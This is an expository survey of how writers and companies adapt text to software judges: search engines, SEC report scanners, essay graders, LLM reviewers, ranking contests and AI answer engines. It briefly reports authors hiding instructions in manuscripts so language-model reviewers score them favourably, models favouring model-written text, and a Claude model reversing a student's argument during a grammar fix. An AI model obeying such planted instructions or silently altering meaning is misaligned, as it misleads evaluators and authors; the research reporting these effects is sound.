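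*Is Google Getting Worse?* describes a constant struggle between search engines and spammers that neither side wins for long. Google's results contained less affiliate spam at the end of the year studied than at the start. Wording became more repetitive on all the search engines, which the researchers take as a sign that text quality declined. One year of data cannot settle whether Google was worse in 2023 than in 2013.

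Google replied in Gizmodo's *You're Not Imagining It* that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and did not reflect the billions of searches people make every day. It also pointed out that the study had found Google improving and ahead of its rivals, and said that others had found its results much better for other kinds of search. The first point is fair. The researchers chose reviews because the conflict of interest there is so strong. But the findings about reviews still stand, and Google does not lead on every test. *The enshittification of online search?* compared results for 1,467 questions about the programming language Python in October 2023. It treated Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions, as the best source, an assumption it describes as imperfect. Stack Overflow came first in 61.2% of Bing's results and 19.4% of Google's.

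Later updates are harder to assess. Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* notes that the study's data stop before the November 2023 review update, and that Google would no longer confirm later ones. Outsiders therefore no longer have the dates they would need to link changes in the results to changes in the software.

### The spam rules of March 2024

On March 5, 2024, Google (2024) announced that it had made identifying helpful content part of its core ranking systems and no longer used a single signal or system to do it. It also announced three new spam rules, one of which bans "scaled content abuse", the mass production of pages to manipulate rankings. This rule widened an older one on automatically generated text, because it was not always clear whether software alone had produced low-quality pages. The ban now also covers pages written by people,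 including hired freelancers.

Another rule deals with people who buy an expired web address for its reputation. Google's example is a former medical site's address that now hosts poor casino pages. The third rule, which took effect in May, forbids well-known sites from hosting other companies' pages without close oversight when the aim is to exploit the site's good ranking. Bevendorff and colleagues had found that magazines were the most common newcomers among the sites that appeared most often, and inferred that adding a cheap review section to a respectable site was profitable. The rule covers only material from outside companies, so a magazine can still write poor reviews itself.

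### Search results since the new rules

In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) compared results from before and after the new rules. They ran 1.4 million searches, taken from social media posts, in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. Only about a third of the pages from one round still appeared for the same search in the next. The average quality score of the websites rose only from 0.782 to 0.792, although Google completed three core updates and two spam updates during the study. However, the score rates whole websites, so it would not change if a reputable site cut the padding from its articles.

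Newer evidence for Bing concerns AI-generated text. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) gave Bing 10,000 how-to questions between February and August 2025. It could classify 18,169 of the sites in the results, and found that language models had written most of the text on 13.6% of them. The true share is probably higher, because its detector misses text from newer models. Bing ranked these sites almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12 for these sites and 11 for the rest.

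Some of these sites had clearly been built for search traffic and advertising, though text from a language model is not necessarily optimized. Eighteen of the sites in the wider study shared one Google advertising account and had over 290,000 posts between them. Each covered a single narrow keyword, such as eggs, and credited every article to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Other sites had taken over old addresses, such as CGS.org, which once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted blog posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos. Google's rules describe both practices, but the searches were run on Bing, so the results don't show how well Google enforces those rules.

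Google has meanwhile begun placing AI Overviews, which are answers written by a language model, above the ranked pages. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that 51.5% of a representative set of real searches produced one.

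## Texts written for software that judges them, 2003 to 2026

The effect of optimization is hard to isolate in studies of web pages because search rankings change for so many reasons. Company reports offer better evidence. Companies whose shares trade in the United States file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which keeps them in a public database and logs the downloads. Many investors now use programs to scan these reports for good or bad news. In 2011 two researchers published a list of words that such programs came to use, so there is a known date after which companies could look up part of the scoring rule.

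### Programs that read company reports

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, studied whether companies write differently when they expect programs to read their reports. They counted a download as a machine's if the SEC's logs identified a web crawler, or if one internet address fetched the reports of more than 50 companies in a day, which few people would do by hand. According to *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), NBER's summary of the work, machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, and from 39% to 78% of all downloads.

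This measure is an upper limit, since a program can download a report that no one analyses. The two largest downloaders the researchers could name were Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, hedge funds that trade using mathematical models, with over half a million downloads each. The top twenty they could name were all banks or investment firms, but together these made only about 2.5 million downloads, so the source of most machine downloads remains unidentified.

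Trading records show that at least some of these programs acted on what they read. When a company's machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, the first trade after a report appeared came 7 to 12 seconds sooner, and the effect was stronger for reports that software could process easily. The gap between the shares' buying and selling prices also widened just after publication. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that fast programs gain an advantage over other investors from public information.

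Companies with more machine readers also formatted their reports in ways that made them easier for software to read. The researchers scored each report on five features, including how easily a program could separate tables from text and extract the numbers. A one-standard-deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with a 0.24-standard-deviation increase in this score. Other downloads, which presumably came mostly from people, had no clear relationship with the score.

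### The word list of 2011

A program can judge the mood of a report simply by counting its negative words. Researchers had long used the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, a general list that treats words such as "tax" and "liability" as negative, although accountants use them every day. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of negative words for financial writing, including "restatement", "misstatement" and "declined".

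Cao and colleagues treated this as a natural experiment, an outside event that changed some companies' incentives more than others'. Every company could now look up which words would count against it, but the list mattered most to those with many machine readers. The researchers compared how much these companies changed after 2011 with how much the others did, a method called difference-in-differences.

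Suppose listed negative words made up 1.5% of every company's reports before 2011, then 1.3% at companies with many machine readers and 1.4% at the rest. A better economy might explain the drop of 0.1 percentage points that both groups share, so the method subtracts it, leaving 0.1 points as the estimated effect of machine readership.

The real effect was about as large as in this example. NBER reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of machine downloads was associated with a drop of 0.1 percentage points in the share of listed negative words. In a 50,000-word report, that is about 50 fewer negative words, or about one in fifteen if 1.5% of the words were negative to begin with.

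The Harvard list helps check whether companies with many machine readers simply had better news. If they had, they would probably have used fewer negative words of every kind. But their use of words on the Harvard list did not fall, and it rose slightly when the researchers compared each company with its own earlier reports. One would expect this if writers were replacing words on the other list with synonyms. For example, a company can write that sales "were lower" instead of "declined" without changing the meaning for a person. Companies with many machine readers and those with few had also followed similar trends until 2011.

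After the list appeared, use of "correction" fell by 37.6%, "restatement" by 32.5% and "misstatement" by 18%. These figures alone are weak evidence that the list caused the drop, because companies would also use the words less if they had made fewer accounting errors.

Loughran and McDonald had also listed words about lawsuits, such as "claimant", words of uncertainty, such as "approximate", and words that sound hesitant or very sure, such as "possibly" and "always". Companies with many machine readers cut back on these words too. Heavy use of them had been useful to investors because it predicted trouble such as fraud, lawsuits and weak financial controls. If a company deletes "possibly" without becoming surer of its facts, it misleads human readers as well as programs.

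### The same test with BERT

Software that counts words from a list of negative terms might classify "The concern about a possible delay is unwarranted" as bad news, because it contains "concern" and "delay". BERT, released in 2018, gave investors a way to judge whole sentences, so avoiding the listed words would no longer be enough to keep a text from being scored as negative.

Cao and colleagues repeated their test on reports from 2016 to 2019, using the share of sentences that BERT classed as negative. Their download data ended in 2016, so they measured machine readership by the share of a company owned by investment firms that had recently advertised AI jobs. After BERT's release, companies in which these firms held larger stakes reduced their negative sentences more than other companies did. The pattern was the same when the researchers instead used the share of people with IT degrees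 in the states where a company's investors had their headquarters, a measure the company's writing could hardly have influenced. However, the BERT test used fewer than 7,000 observations, compared with about 158,000 for the word list, and the result for AI ownership was only modestly significant (t = −2.13).

The published version of *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the effect was stronger among companies that needed outside financing and among those that faced less risk of a lawsuit. Both findings fit the idea that companies chose their words deliberately, because a company seeking money has more to gain from a favourable score, and one that investors are likely to sue takes a greater risk by playing down bad news.

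The researchers also analysed 43,462 speeches from conference calls between 2010 and 2016, since some investors run recordings of executives through software that estimates emotion. Managers sounded more positive when their company had more machine readers, even after the researchers accounted for how far its earnings had beaten or missed expectations. This evidence is weaker than the word-list result because it does not compare speech before and after a particular event.

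### What the company study leaves open

The strongest alternative explanation is the recovery from the 2008 financial crisis. Companies use words like "restructuring" and "writeoff" more in bad years, and a finance word list is likely to contain more such words than a general one. If companies popular with computerized investors recovered faster than others, they could have produced the same pattern without adapting their writing to software. The similar trends before 2011 and the BERT result several years later are evidence against this explanation, but they don't rule it out.

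The study also has no direct evidence of intent. Someone drafting a report may have followed a consultant's advice, or copied the style of reports that investors had received well, without seeing the list. That would still be adaptation to machine readers, through herding. The study does not show whether the changes did any harm, because the researchers measured the wording of reports but did not test whether people understood the new wording less well.

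Companies now get similar advice about language models. *AI is sitting in on your earnings call*, a guide from the public relations agency WE Communications, suggests asking whether an AI-generated summary would reflect the story that investors "are meant to take away". The agency says the goal is to reduce ambiguity, not to "game" AI. Some of its advice would help people too, such as checking that a press release and an executive's answers agree. But a company that asks the question about the summary is comparing it with the impression the company wants to leave, and that impression may be wrong.

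### Tags that leave the words alone

Since 2009 the SEC has gradually required companies to label the figures in their accounts in a format called XBRL. Each label identifies a number as, say, revenue in US dollars for a particular year. Without the labels, software has to work this out from the layout of a table, which varies between companies.

A company can add these labels without changing a word or a number in its report, so they neither help nor harm a person reading it on paper. An XBRL label is harder to abuse than the keywords meta tag was, because it belongs to a particular figure and anyone can check whether the two match. In 2019 the SEC began phasing in a newer version of the format that puts the labels in the same document people read, which makes it harder for the human and machine versions to differ.

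### Essays for automated graders

Ellis Page, who developed automated essay grading in the 1960s, knew that a computer could not tell whether a writer had chosen the right word. According to *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020), he had it measure things that tend to go with good writing, such as the proportion of uncommon words. E-rater, a grading program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), works on the same principle. It gives credit for long and rare words and for the number and length of an essay's parts. Its developers chose the weights so that its scores would come close to those of human graders.

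A student can supply these features without writing well. In 2001 Powers and colleagues invited experts to trick e-rater and found that even repeating the same paragraphs over and over could raise the score. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes this test and a later, more reassuring one, in which researchers replaced up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms and the score stayed the same for 80% to 90% of essays.

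In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates built BABEL, a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense. One of its essays includes the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to an online practice version of the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, and the scoring program e-rater gave 16 of them the top score of 6. Fourteen of those were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the 1,000-word limit.

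ETS researchers then ran 106,239 BABEL essays through e-rater. The 2014 version gave most of them a 4 or a 5, and a newer version scored them somewhat lower. No human graded these essays, but they were obviously nonsense. Cahill and colleagues built a detector that correctly classified all 41,260 essays in a test set, about half of them from BABEL. It flagged fewer than a hundred of 434,656 essays by real students, and human graders had given almost all of the flagged essays the lowest score or judged them impossible to score. They also note that in important exams, ETS sends an essay to additional human graders if e-rater's score is far from the human one.

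Perelman replied that the detector solved a problem that didn't exist, since students can't use BABEL in an exam. But they can memorize long words and pad their paragraphs. ETS researchers had found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China over half a point higher on average than human graders did. One explanation they suggested was that coaching schools there have students memorize long passages. E-rater would score a well-built passage highly, while a person might notice that it was slightly off the subject.

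Language models have since made fluent essays available to anyone. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected 200 essays from each of ten models and had both e-rater and professional GRE graders score them. The graders did not know that a machine had written any of the essays.

| Model | Average from human graders | Average from e-rater |
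| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 |
| Gemini | 4.78 | 5.08 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 |
| Llama (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 |

The gap between e-rater and human graders was widest for Llama, the weakest model. E-rater gave 78.5% of the Llama essays a 4 or more, while human graders gave 1.5% of them such a score. Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap to essays with "almost impeccable language usage but with shallow meanings". Nobody had told the models how e-rater worked, so the essays were not optimized for it. They scored well because good grammar and a wide vocabulary had been reliable signs of ability when people wrote all the essays. ETS says that the problem mostly concerns unsupervised assignments, since test centres can keep AI tools out.

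### Language models as reviewers

Language models take account of meaning in ways that e-rater could not, so nonsense is less likely to fool them. But authors may still gain by learning what the models reward. A detection program called Pangram classed 21% of the roughly 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, as AI-generated. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared about 9,000 of these with 9,000 reviews that people had written. The study used only papers that had received one review of each kind, so the quality of the papers cannot explain the differences between the two sets of reviews.

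The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, and the human ones 4.13. The paper's abstract puts the difference at a full point, but on these averages it is 0.3. Human reviews were 58% more likely than AI-generated ones to criticize a paper's clarity, 32% more likely to praise it and 32% more likely to comment on the relevance of the research. AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to discuss reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work and get the same result) and 84% more likely to discuss whether a method would work on a larger scale.

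These figures depend on two other programs. Pangram classified reviews as AI-generated or not, and GPT-4o sorted the comments into categories. Reviewers who have a language model write their reviews may also differ from those who don't. Someone with little time might have written a generous and superficial review without one.

If the pattern is real, rewriting a confusing explanation would help an author less with an AI reviewer than with a human one, and adding a paragraph on reproducibility would help more. This could be good for science if authors also published their code and data, but they might write the paragraph without doing so. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews, not how authors respond to them, so the effect on papers is still a prediction. Some authors have tried a cruder method, hiding instructions in their manuscripts for language models to review them favourably. People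 found such manuscripts in 2025, and some conferences declared the practice misconduct.

A paper's subject may also affect its score. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two language models score published journal articles and looked at which words were more common in the titles and abstracts of high-scoring ones. GPT-OSS-120B tended to give higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells than to work involving surveys, patients and students. This alone doesn't prove bias, because the studies of viruses may have been better. But Gemma 3 27B gave relatively higher scores to machine-learning research than GPT-OSS-120B did, and Thelwall concludes that at least one of the models is biased. If universities used such scores to judge researchers, some might move to subjects that score well, much as Demand Media chose its articles from search data.

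### Whether models prefer text written by models

In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), researchers asked language models to choose between two texts about the same thing, such as two descriptions of a product or two abstracts of a paper. The models favoured text that language models had written. They may have been biased, or that text may have been better. One of the instructions for writing product descriptions was to make them "attractive to buyers", so the models may have chosen some of these because they were good advertisements.

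*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that language models comparing résumés consistently preferred their own to those written by people, even after the researchers controlled for the quality of the content. The preference was stronger in larger models, possibly because they are more sensitive to a style like their own.

An applicant who knew which model an employer used could therefore benefit from having the same model rewrite their résumé, without gaining any new qualification. Applicants who wrote their own would be at a disadvantage. If everyone used the model, the advantage would disappear and the employer would receive many similar résumés.

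The preference does not appear in every test. In a test by Bagga and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's rewrites lowered the rank of product listings, and in the test by Kong and colleagues, Claude often chose the original descriptions. Whether a rewrite helps seems to depend on which model writes it, which model judges it and what the writing model was told to do.

Rewriting can also change what an author meant. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had three language models revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. They compared these revisions with the students' own. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, while the students typically changed their use of any part of speech by less than 5%.

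One student had argued that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh their drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. The researchers asked a Claude model to correct the grammar. It deleted "perhaps" and swapped the benefits and the drawbacks. The essay now said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready.

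## Experiments on writers competing for rank, 2017 to 2026

Cao and colleagues could compare company reports from before and after 2011 because the word list came out on a known date. Search engines seldom provide such a date, and web pages change for many reasons besides rank. Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, point out that even the search companies' ranking records would not show why a publisher changed a page. A shop that rewrites its page on garden chairs may want a higher rank, or it may have new chairs to sell. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, note that a search engine's index and ranking function also keep changing, and that different users may get different rankings.

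A 2020 study of real web pages found that the pages ranking high for a query grew more alike over time, but competition for rank may not have been the cause. For example, several shops will revise their pages in much the same way when a manufacturer brings out a new model.

A ranking competition avoids most of these problems. The researchers choose the query, the starting text and the ranking function, and show the writers only how the texts ranked. They can run the same contest twice, changing one thing, and see whether the writers respond to the change.

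### Why losers copy winners

Raifer and colleagues recruited 52 students from a course on information retrieval, the science behind search engines. They chose 31 queries that businesses would want to rank for, such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet", and usually had five students compete for each. Each student entered three contests. The students began with an example of a relevant text and wrote plain texts of up to 150 words. After each of eight rounds, they saw all the texts for their query in ranked order and could revise their own. High ranks earned extra credit in the exam.

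The hidden ranking function combined 25 measures, including the share of the query's words that a text contained and the variety of its vocabulary. Students could copy parts of other texts, but a complete copy went to the bottom of the ranking.

Raifer and colleagues used game theory to work out what a sensible writer would do in this position. Suppose that texts differ in only one way, such as how often they use the query's words, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rises up to some best point and then falls, but the writers don't know where that point is. If a text at 0.2 loses to a text at 0.6, the best point must be above 0.2, because otherwise the score would fall from 0.2 to 0.6 and the text at 0.2 would have won. So the loser should move up the scale, towards the winner. The winner should stay put, since its text may already be the best.

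The formal version assumes that changing a text takes a little effort, and that bigger changes take more. It also assumes that writers want to limit their regret, which is the gap between what they earned and what they could have earned if they had known the ranking function. If so, there is a stable outcome in which each loser moves only as far as the nearest text that could still be the best, and therefore approaches the winner in small steps.

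The best ranking functions don't have a single peak like this, and neither did the one in the contest, but the argument only requires that writers act as if there were one. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), which studies writers who want to rank for several queries at once, also found some evidence that they do.

The students behaved much as the theory predicted. Raifer and colleagues looked at texts that lost at least four rounds in a row before winning. On several measures, these texts moved towards the previous winners' values, whether they had started higher or lower. This is good evidence of copying, because students who were only following a general rule, such as "use the query's words more", would all have changed their texts in the same direction.

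The researchers also trained a program to predict which losing text would win the next round. They gave it information on how each text had changed and how similar it was to the last winner, but not on how the ranking function worked. It correctly classified 87.8% of the texts as winners or losers, while a program that predicted that every text would lose would have scored 75.3%.

Five paid annotators judged whether each text was relevant to its query, and the share of relevant texts fell over the eight rounds. The contest's rules were partly responsible, though Raifer and colleagues see the decline as a harmful effect of search optimization. From the second round on, the ranking function favored texts that differed from the relevant example, and students responded by adding noise and irrelevant information. The figures on keyword stuffing are better evidence of that effect. Stuffing mostly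 declined until the fifth round, when the researchers increased the reward for ranking high, and then it rose again.

### Contests with a planted winner

If writers copy whatever ranks first, whoever controls first place can influence what they write. *Driving the Herd* tested this with 100 students in 240 contests of five rounds each. In each contest, two students competed with each other and with texts that students had written for the 2017 study. The two believed these texts came from live opponents. In most contests, the researchers put a text of their own in first place, regardless of its score. They planted four kinds of text, illustrated here with the query "barbados".

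| Kind of planted text | Example | How the students' texts changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covers only one subtopic | The island's flag | Moved towards that subtopic more than towards another one |
| Contains the query word but is irrelevant | Two pirates with links to the island | Became much less relevant |
| Very short | Two sentences on the island's rock and size | Became much shorter for four rounds, then slightly longer |
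| Relevant but avoids the query word | Calls the island "Bimshire" | Used the query's words less, then partly recovered |

The change in length shows how closely the students followed the winner. The short planted texts averaged 30.3 words, while the examples that students started from averaged 133.1. The irrelevant planted texts happened to be a little short too, at 118.6 words, and students in those contests shortened their texts by much less. Those students copied a feature that the researchers were not trying to promote, and across the contests, students cut more when the planted text was shorter.

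The result for query words is more surprising, because these students were learning how search engines work and knew that nearly all of them rank pages higher for containing the query's words. The hidden ranking function did too. Yet when a text without those words came first, the students removed the words from their own texts. Some lost rank as a result, and the words became more common again in the last round or two. Writers can therefore recover from copying the wrong thing, at least when they get a clear result after every attempt. A website owner may wait weeks for a result and then not know whether the page or the ranking function caused it.

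The researchers also tried to steer students without planting an example. In these contests, the ranking function scored each student's text by its similarity to five texts, hidden from the students, on a chosen subtopic. The students' vocabulary moved further towards the subtopic than it did when the researchers planted an example. But annotators found the students' texts significantly more relevant to the chosen subtopic than to the other one only when the researchers had planted an example. Perhaps students who see only rankings pick up the right words without writing much more about the subject.

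Search companies have no obvious reason to plant texts, but a ranking function can have an unintended bias. *Driving the Herd* cites a well-known scoring method that favours short documents, which could lead publishers to write shorter ones. A publisher could also exploit herding by getting a misleading page to the top and waiting for others to imitate it. Kurland and Tennenholtz worry that false news and hate speech could spread this way. Steering other publishers would be harder than in the experiment, where the planted text stayed in first place no matter what the students wrote, because a real page would have to keep its rank while competing with good copies of itself.

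### How ranking narrows the range of topics

Herding makes pages on one subject more alike, and competition for first place can also affect which subjects people write about. Suppose 60% of the people who search for "jaguar" want the car and 40% want the animal, and the search engine can't distinguish the two groups. Three writers each produce one page, and each wants it to come first as often as possible.

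If the engine always puts the more likely topic first, a page about the animal never comes first. All three writers therefore choose the car, and each comes first in a third of the searches. Listing the animal second would not change their choice, because these writers gain only from first place.

Now suppose the engine puts a page about the animal first in 40% of searches, chosen at random. If one writer covers the animal and two cover the car, the animal writer comes first in 40% of searches and each car writer in 30%. If the animal writer switched to the car, each of the three would come first in 20%, assuming the engine used someone else's page for the searches reserved for the animal. Even if the engine gave those searches to the car pages, each writer would come first in only a third of searches, which is still less than 40%. A car writer who switched to the animal would share the 40%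 and drop from 30% to 20%. No writer gains by switching, so both topics keep at least one page.

Under the random rule, the first result is right for 52% of searchers (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), down from 60%, because the engine still has no information about what each person wants. But people who wanted the animal could find nothing by these writers under the old rule, and now they can find a page in the top three results. Whether the change is worth making depends on how often people look past the first result.

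Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, studied a simpler case in which the engine knows the topic of each search. Suppose two-thirds of searches are about one topic and one-third about another, and two writers choose one topic each. They could serve every searcher by choosing different topics. But if both choose the popular topic, each comes first in a third of all searches and would gain nothing by switching, because the other topic also makes up a third. As a result, a third of searches may go unanswered.

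Game theorists measure such losses by the "price of anarchy", the best possible total benefit divided by the total in the worst stable outcome. Here it is 1 divided by 2/3, or 1.5. Ben Basat and colleagues prove that no ranking function can guarantee a lower figure when each page covers one topic and both writers are equally good at every topic, so ranking pages by relevance is as good as any other method in that case.

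Relevance ranking can do worse than the alternatives when writers are better at some topics than others, or when one page can cover two topics. Ben Basat and colleagues give the example of a web page with some sections that contain information found on no other page. A publisher who mainly wants to rank for the common material may delete those sections because they make the page look less focused. *Rethinking Search Engines and Recommendation Systems* suggests that engines should sometimes rank a broader page above a narrower one that scores slightly higher. This makes results only slightly worse for the searcher and gives the publisher a reason to keep the rare information, but it also makes rankings less stable.

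In these models, a publisher benefits exactly as much as the reader does. That assumption may be roughly true of an encyclopedia, but it poorly describes a review site that earns affiliate commissions.

### Language models as contestants

Contests between students are slow and expensive. To test a new ranking function, researchers have to find new contestants, because the old texts were written for a different function. They therefore began using software to write the texts. Kurland and Tennenholtz describe an early program that competed against students by replacing a passage in its text with one from another document. Its texts ranked higher than the students' on average, and judges considered them high quality.

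*CSP* introduced a simulator in which all the writers are language models. LEMSS, another 2025 simulator by the same five researchers, appears to be the same platform under a new name. For CSP, the researchers ran contests of 30 rounds on 30 queries each, with four or five writers per query and small models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. They gave the writers different characters, including an English teacher and a professional editor, and tried three ranking functions, including BM25.

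In each round, a model received the query, its current text and some recent rankings. CSP took this design from Niv Bardas and colleagues, who had tested different ways of presenting the rankings. The two that raised a text's rank the most were pairs of texts from the last three rounds, showing which of each pair had ranked higher, and the full ranked lists from the last two rounds. The CSP team also wrote a version of the instructions that discouraged copying, because copying had been common among students.

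The language models reduced the variety of the texts more than students had in an earlier contest. Ranking may not be the only cause, because all the writers in a contest were the same model playing different characters, and they might have produced similar texts even without a ranking. The researchers also found that the choice of model affected the contests more than the choice of ranking function did, which fits this explanation. A fairer comparison with students would use several models in the same contest.

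Both people and software seem to copy the winner. According to Nachimovsky and colleagues, researchers have observed this in contests among people, between people and software, and among software agents alone.

### Twenty rounds of copying the winning style

Herding would do little harm if the winners were the best pages and others copied what made them good. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, tested whether the style of the winners remains a sign of quality once many writers have adopted it, as Goodhart's law suggests it should not. They used three kinds of product description (retail, video games and books) and three kinds of text for answering questions (web, news and debate). Each of these six domains had 20 queries with five to ten documents per query. The simulation repeated the following steps for 20 rounds:

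1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for each query five times, in different starting orders, and the researchers averaged the results.
2. A statistical model compared the top 10% of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as length, headings and citations, and picked the five that best set the winners apart.
3. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote about 29% of the other documents to bring them closer to the winners' average on those five features. Its instructions told it to keep the facts and not invent new ones.

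Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness before the first round and after every fifth round. Gao and colleagues then calculated the correlation between a document's score and its closeness to the winning style. A correlation of 1 would mean that documents closer to the winning style always scored higher, and 0 would mean that closeness did not predict the score.

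| Domain | Correlation between winning style and quality, start and end | Average quality, start and end | Similarity of documents, start and end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retail | 0.110, 0.063 | 3.51, 3.62 | 0.731, 0.720 |
| Video games | 0.129, 0.062 | 2.27, 2.23 | 0.334, 0.348 |
| Books | 0.022, 0.004 | 3.02, 2.84 | 0.406, 0.419 |
| Web | 0.202, 0.095 | 2.91, 2.83 | 0.513, 0.517 |
| News | 0.164, 0.060 | 2.20, 2.19 | 0.517, 0.524 |
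| Debate | 0.104, 0.039 | 3.03, 3.03 | 0.626, 0.628 |

The correlation fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average. This change was small, and the correlation was weak to begin with, with a highest starting value of about 0.2. The decline was also uneven. In the news domain, the correlation rose to 0.191 by round 15 and then dropped to 0.060 by round 20, so news would have been an exception if the experiment had ended five rounds earlier.

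Rewriting alone might have weakened the correlation, so the researchers ran a control in which GPT-5.4-mini rewrote documents towards randomly chosen features. In the control, the correlation changed by +0.001 for retail, +0.014 for debate and −0.036 for news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main experiment. This suggests that copying the winners caused most of the decline. The debate result is the least convincing because the correlation in its control run started at only 0.009 and could hardly fall any closer to zero.

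The documents did not get much worse. Average quality fell by 0.18 points for books, rose by 0.11 for retail, and changed by 0.08 or less in the other four domains. These scores, which Claude assigned, are only moderately reliable, since their correlation with those of three human annotators was 0.58 on a sample of 60 documents. Invented facts probably don't explain the results, because a separate audit found them in only 3.4% of 3,472 rewrites.

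The documents also did not become much more alike. This seems to conflict with the CSP result, but the two simulations gave their writers different tasks. CSP's writers saw competing texts and could borrow their content, while GPT-5.4-mini saw one document at a time and was given targets for features such as length and headings. Gao and colleagues measured similarity with a program that mainly compares meaning, so two pages about different novels could take on the same layout and still count as different.

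Gao and colleagues were interested in generative engine optimization, so they also checked whether rank was a reasonable stand-in for citation. They had Gemini write answers from the same documents and cite its sources. A randomly chosen cited document ranked higher than a randomly chosen uncited one about 85% of the time.

### What the simulations leave out

Nobody in these experiments reads the texts in order to use them, so a student or a language model can succeed by ranking high even with a text that would drive every visitor away. A shop would lose sales with a page like that, so the experiments may exaggerate how much shops would alter their pages to rank higher. They are probably a better guide to pages that earn money from advertisements, which can profit even from visitors who leave disappointed.

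The feedback is also much clearer than on the web. The students saw every competing text in ranked order after each round, and CHASE calculated which features set the winners apart. Web publishers must guess from a few searches, often after a long delay. But they have far more money at stake than students competing for extra credit, and some have been adapting to Google for over twenty years.

A simulated ranking function usually stays the same, which gives writers time to learn its weaknesses. Google changed its ranking function to deal with content farms, but none of these experiments includes a search company that responds to what writers do. The experiments also have a fixed number of contestants, so no one can add thousands of cheap articles as Demand Media did.

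The experiments mostly test wording, without links, images or reputations that could raise a page's rank. CHASE also gave its ranker every document for each query, so none could be left out because a search engine had failed to find it.

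## Writing to be quoted by AI answer engines, 2023 to 2026

A web page, unlike a document in the CHASE simulation, has to get through several steps before an answer engine can quote it, and style matters at only some of them. Site owners want citations because few people look beyond the answer. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center analysis of 68,879 Google searches. Only 1% of people who saw an AI summary clicked on one of its sources, while 15% clicked on an ordinary result when Google showed no summary.

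### From question to citation

An answer engine splits a question into several searches, so it may still find a page that covers only part of the question. The engine extracts the text of the pages it retrieves, and many engines then cut long pages into passages and keep the ones that best match the search. The language model writes its answer from this material and cites some of it.

| Step | How a page can drop out | What could help |
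| --- | --- | --- |
| Searching | No search matches it, or better-known sites rank higher | Covering related questions in the words people use, and ordinary SEO |
| Fetching and extracting text | The text appears only after a script runs, or menus and notices swamp it | Simpler page code |
| Choosing passages | The answer is spread over several passages, or the right passage never names its subject | Self-contained passages that repeat names |
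| Writing the answer | Another page has a clearer or more specific statement | An answer near the top, figures and quotations |

Most advice to writers follows from the last two rows. A passage that begins "It lasts about twelve years" is useless on its own if the product's name came two paragraphs earlier, so writers repeat the name. They put the answer first because an engine may cut off the end of a long page. They add figures and quotations because a specific statement is easier to cite than a general one.

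CORE's developers follow much of this advice when they promote their rewriting method, which won most often in Kong and colleagues' test of product pages. Their University of Illinois web page, *The Newest Techniques for Improving Visibility in LLM-Based Search*, has a short introduction followed by definitions, a comparison table, a recommendation and three short questions with answers. The answer to "Which should I use?" recommends CORE for controlling where a product ranks. A model could quote that answer without the rest of the page. The page is also easy for people to navigate.

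Tian and colleagues collected 949 pairs of pages. In each pair, an answer engine had retrieved both pages for the same query but cited only one. A language model compared the two and recorded the earliest step at which the uncited page had failed. In 65.5% of pairs, the uncited page lacked the information needed to answer the query, such as a page on British tax deadlines retrieved for a question about American ones. In 23.6%, software could not fetch or read the page properly. Poor presentation accounted for only 5.4%, and causes outside the page, such as another site's reputation, for 5.5%. The method probably undercounts poor presentation, because it records only the first failure. Still, most of these pages needed different information, which restyling could not have supplied.

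### The first experiment

Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the idea that rewording a page could give it a larger share of an AI engine's answer, in a paper released in 2023 and published at a conference in 2024. They assembled 10,000 queries, including real Google and Bing searches, essay questions from an Oxford college and questions written by GPT-4, and set aside 1,000 for the test. For each query, they took Google's top five results and picked one at random. A language model rewrote that page in nine ways, one at a time. GPT-3.5 then answered the query using the five pages.

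Three of the edits added quotations, statistics or references to sources. Three others made the page more fluent, simpler or more authoritative in tone. The rest added technical terms, unusual words or more words from the query (keyword stuffing).

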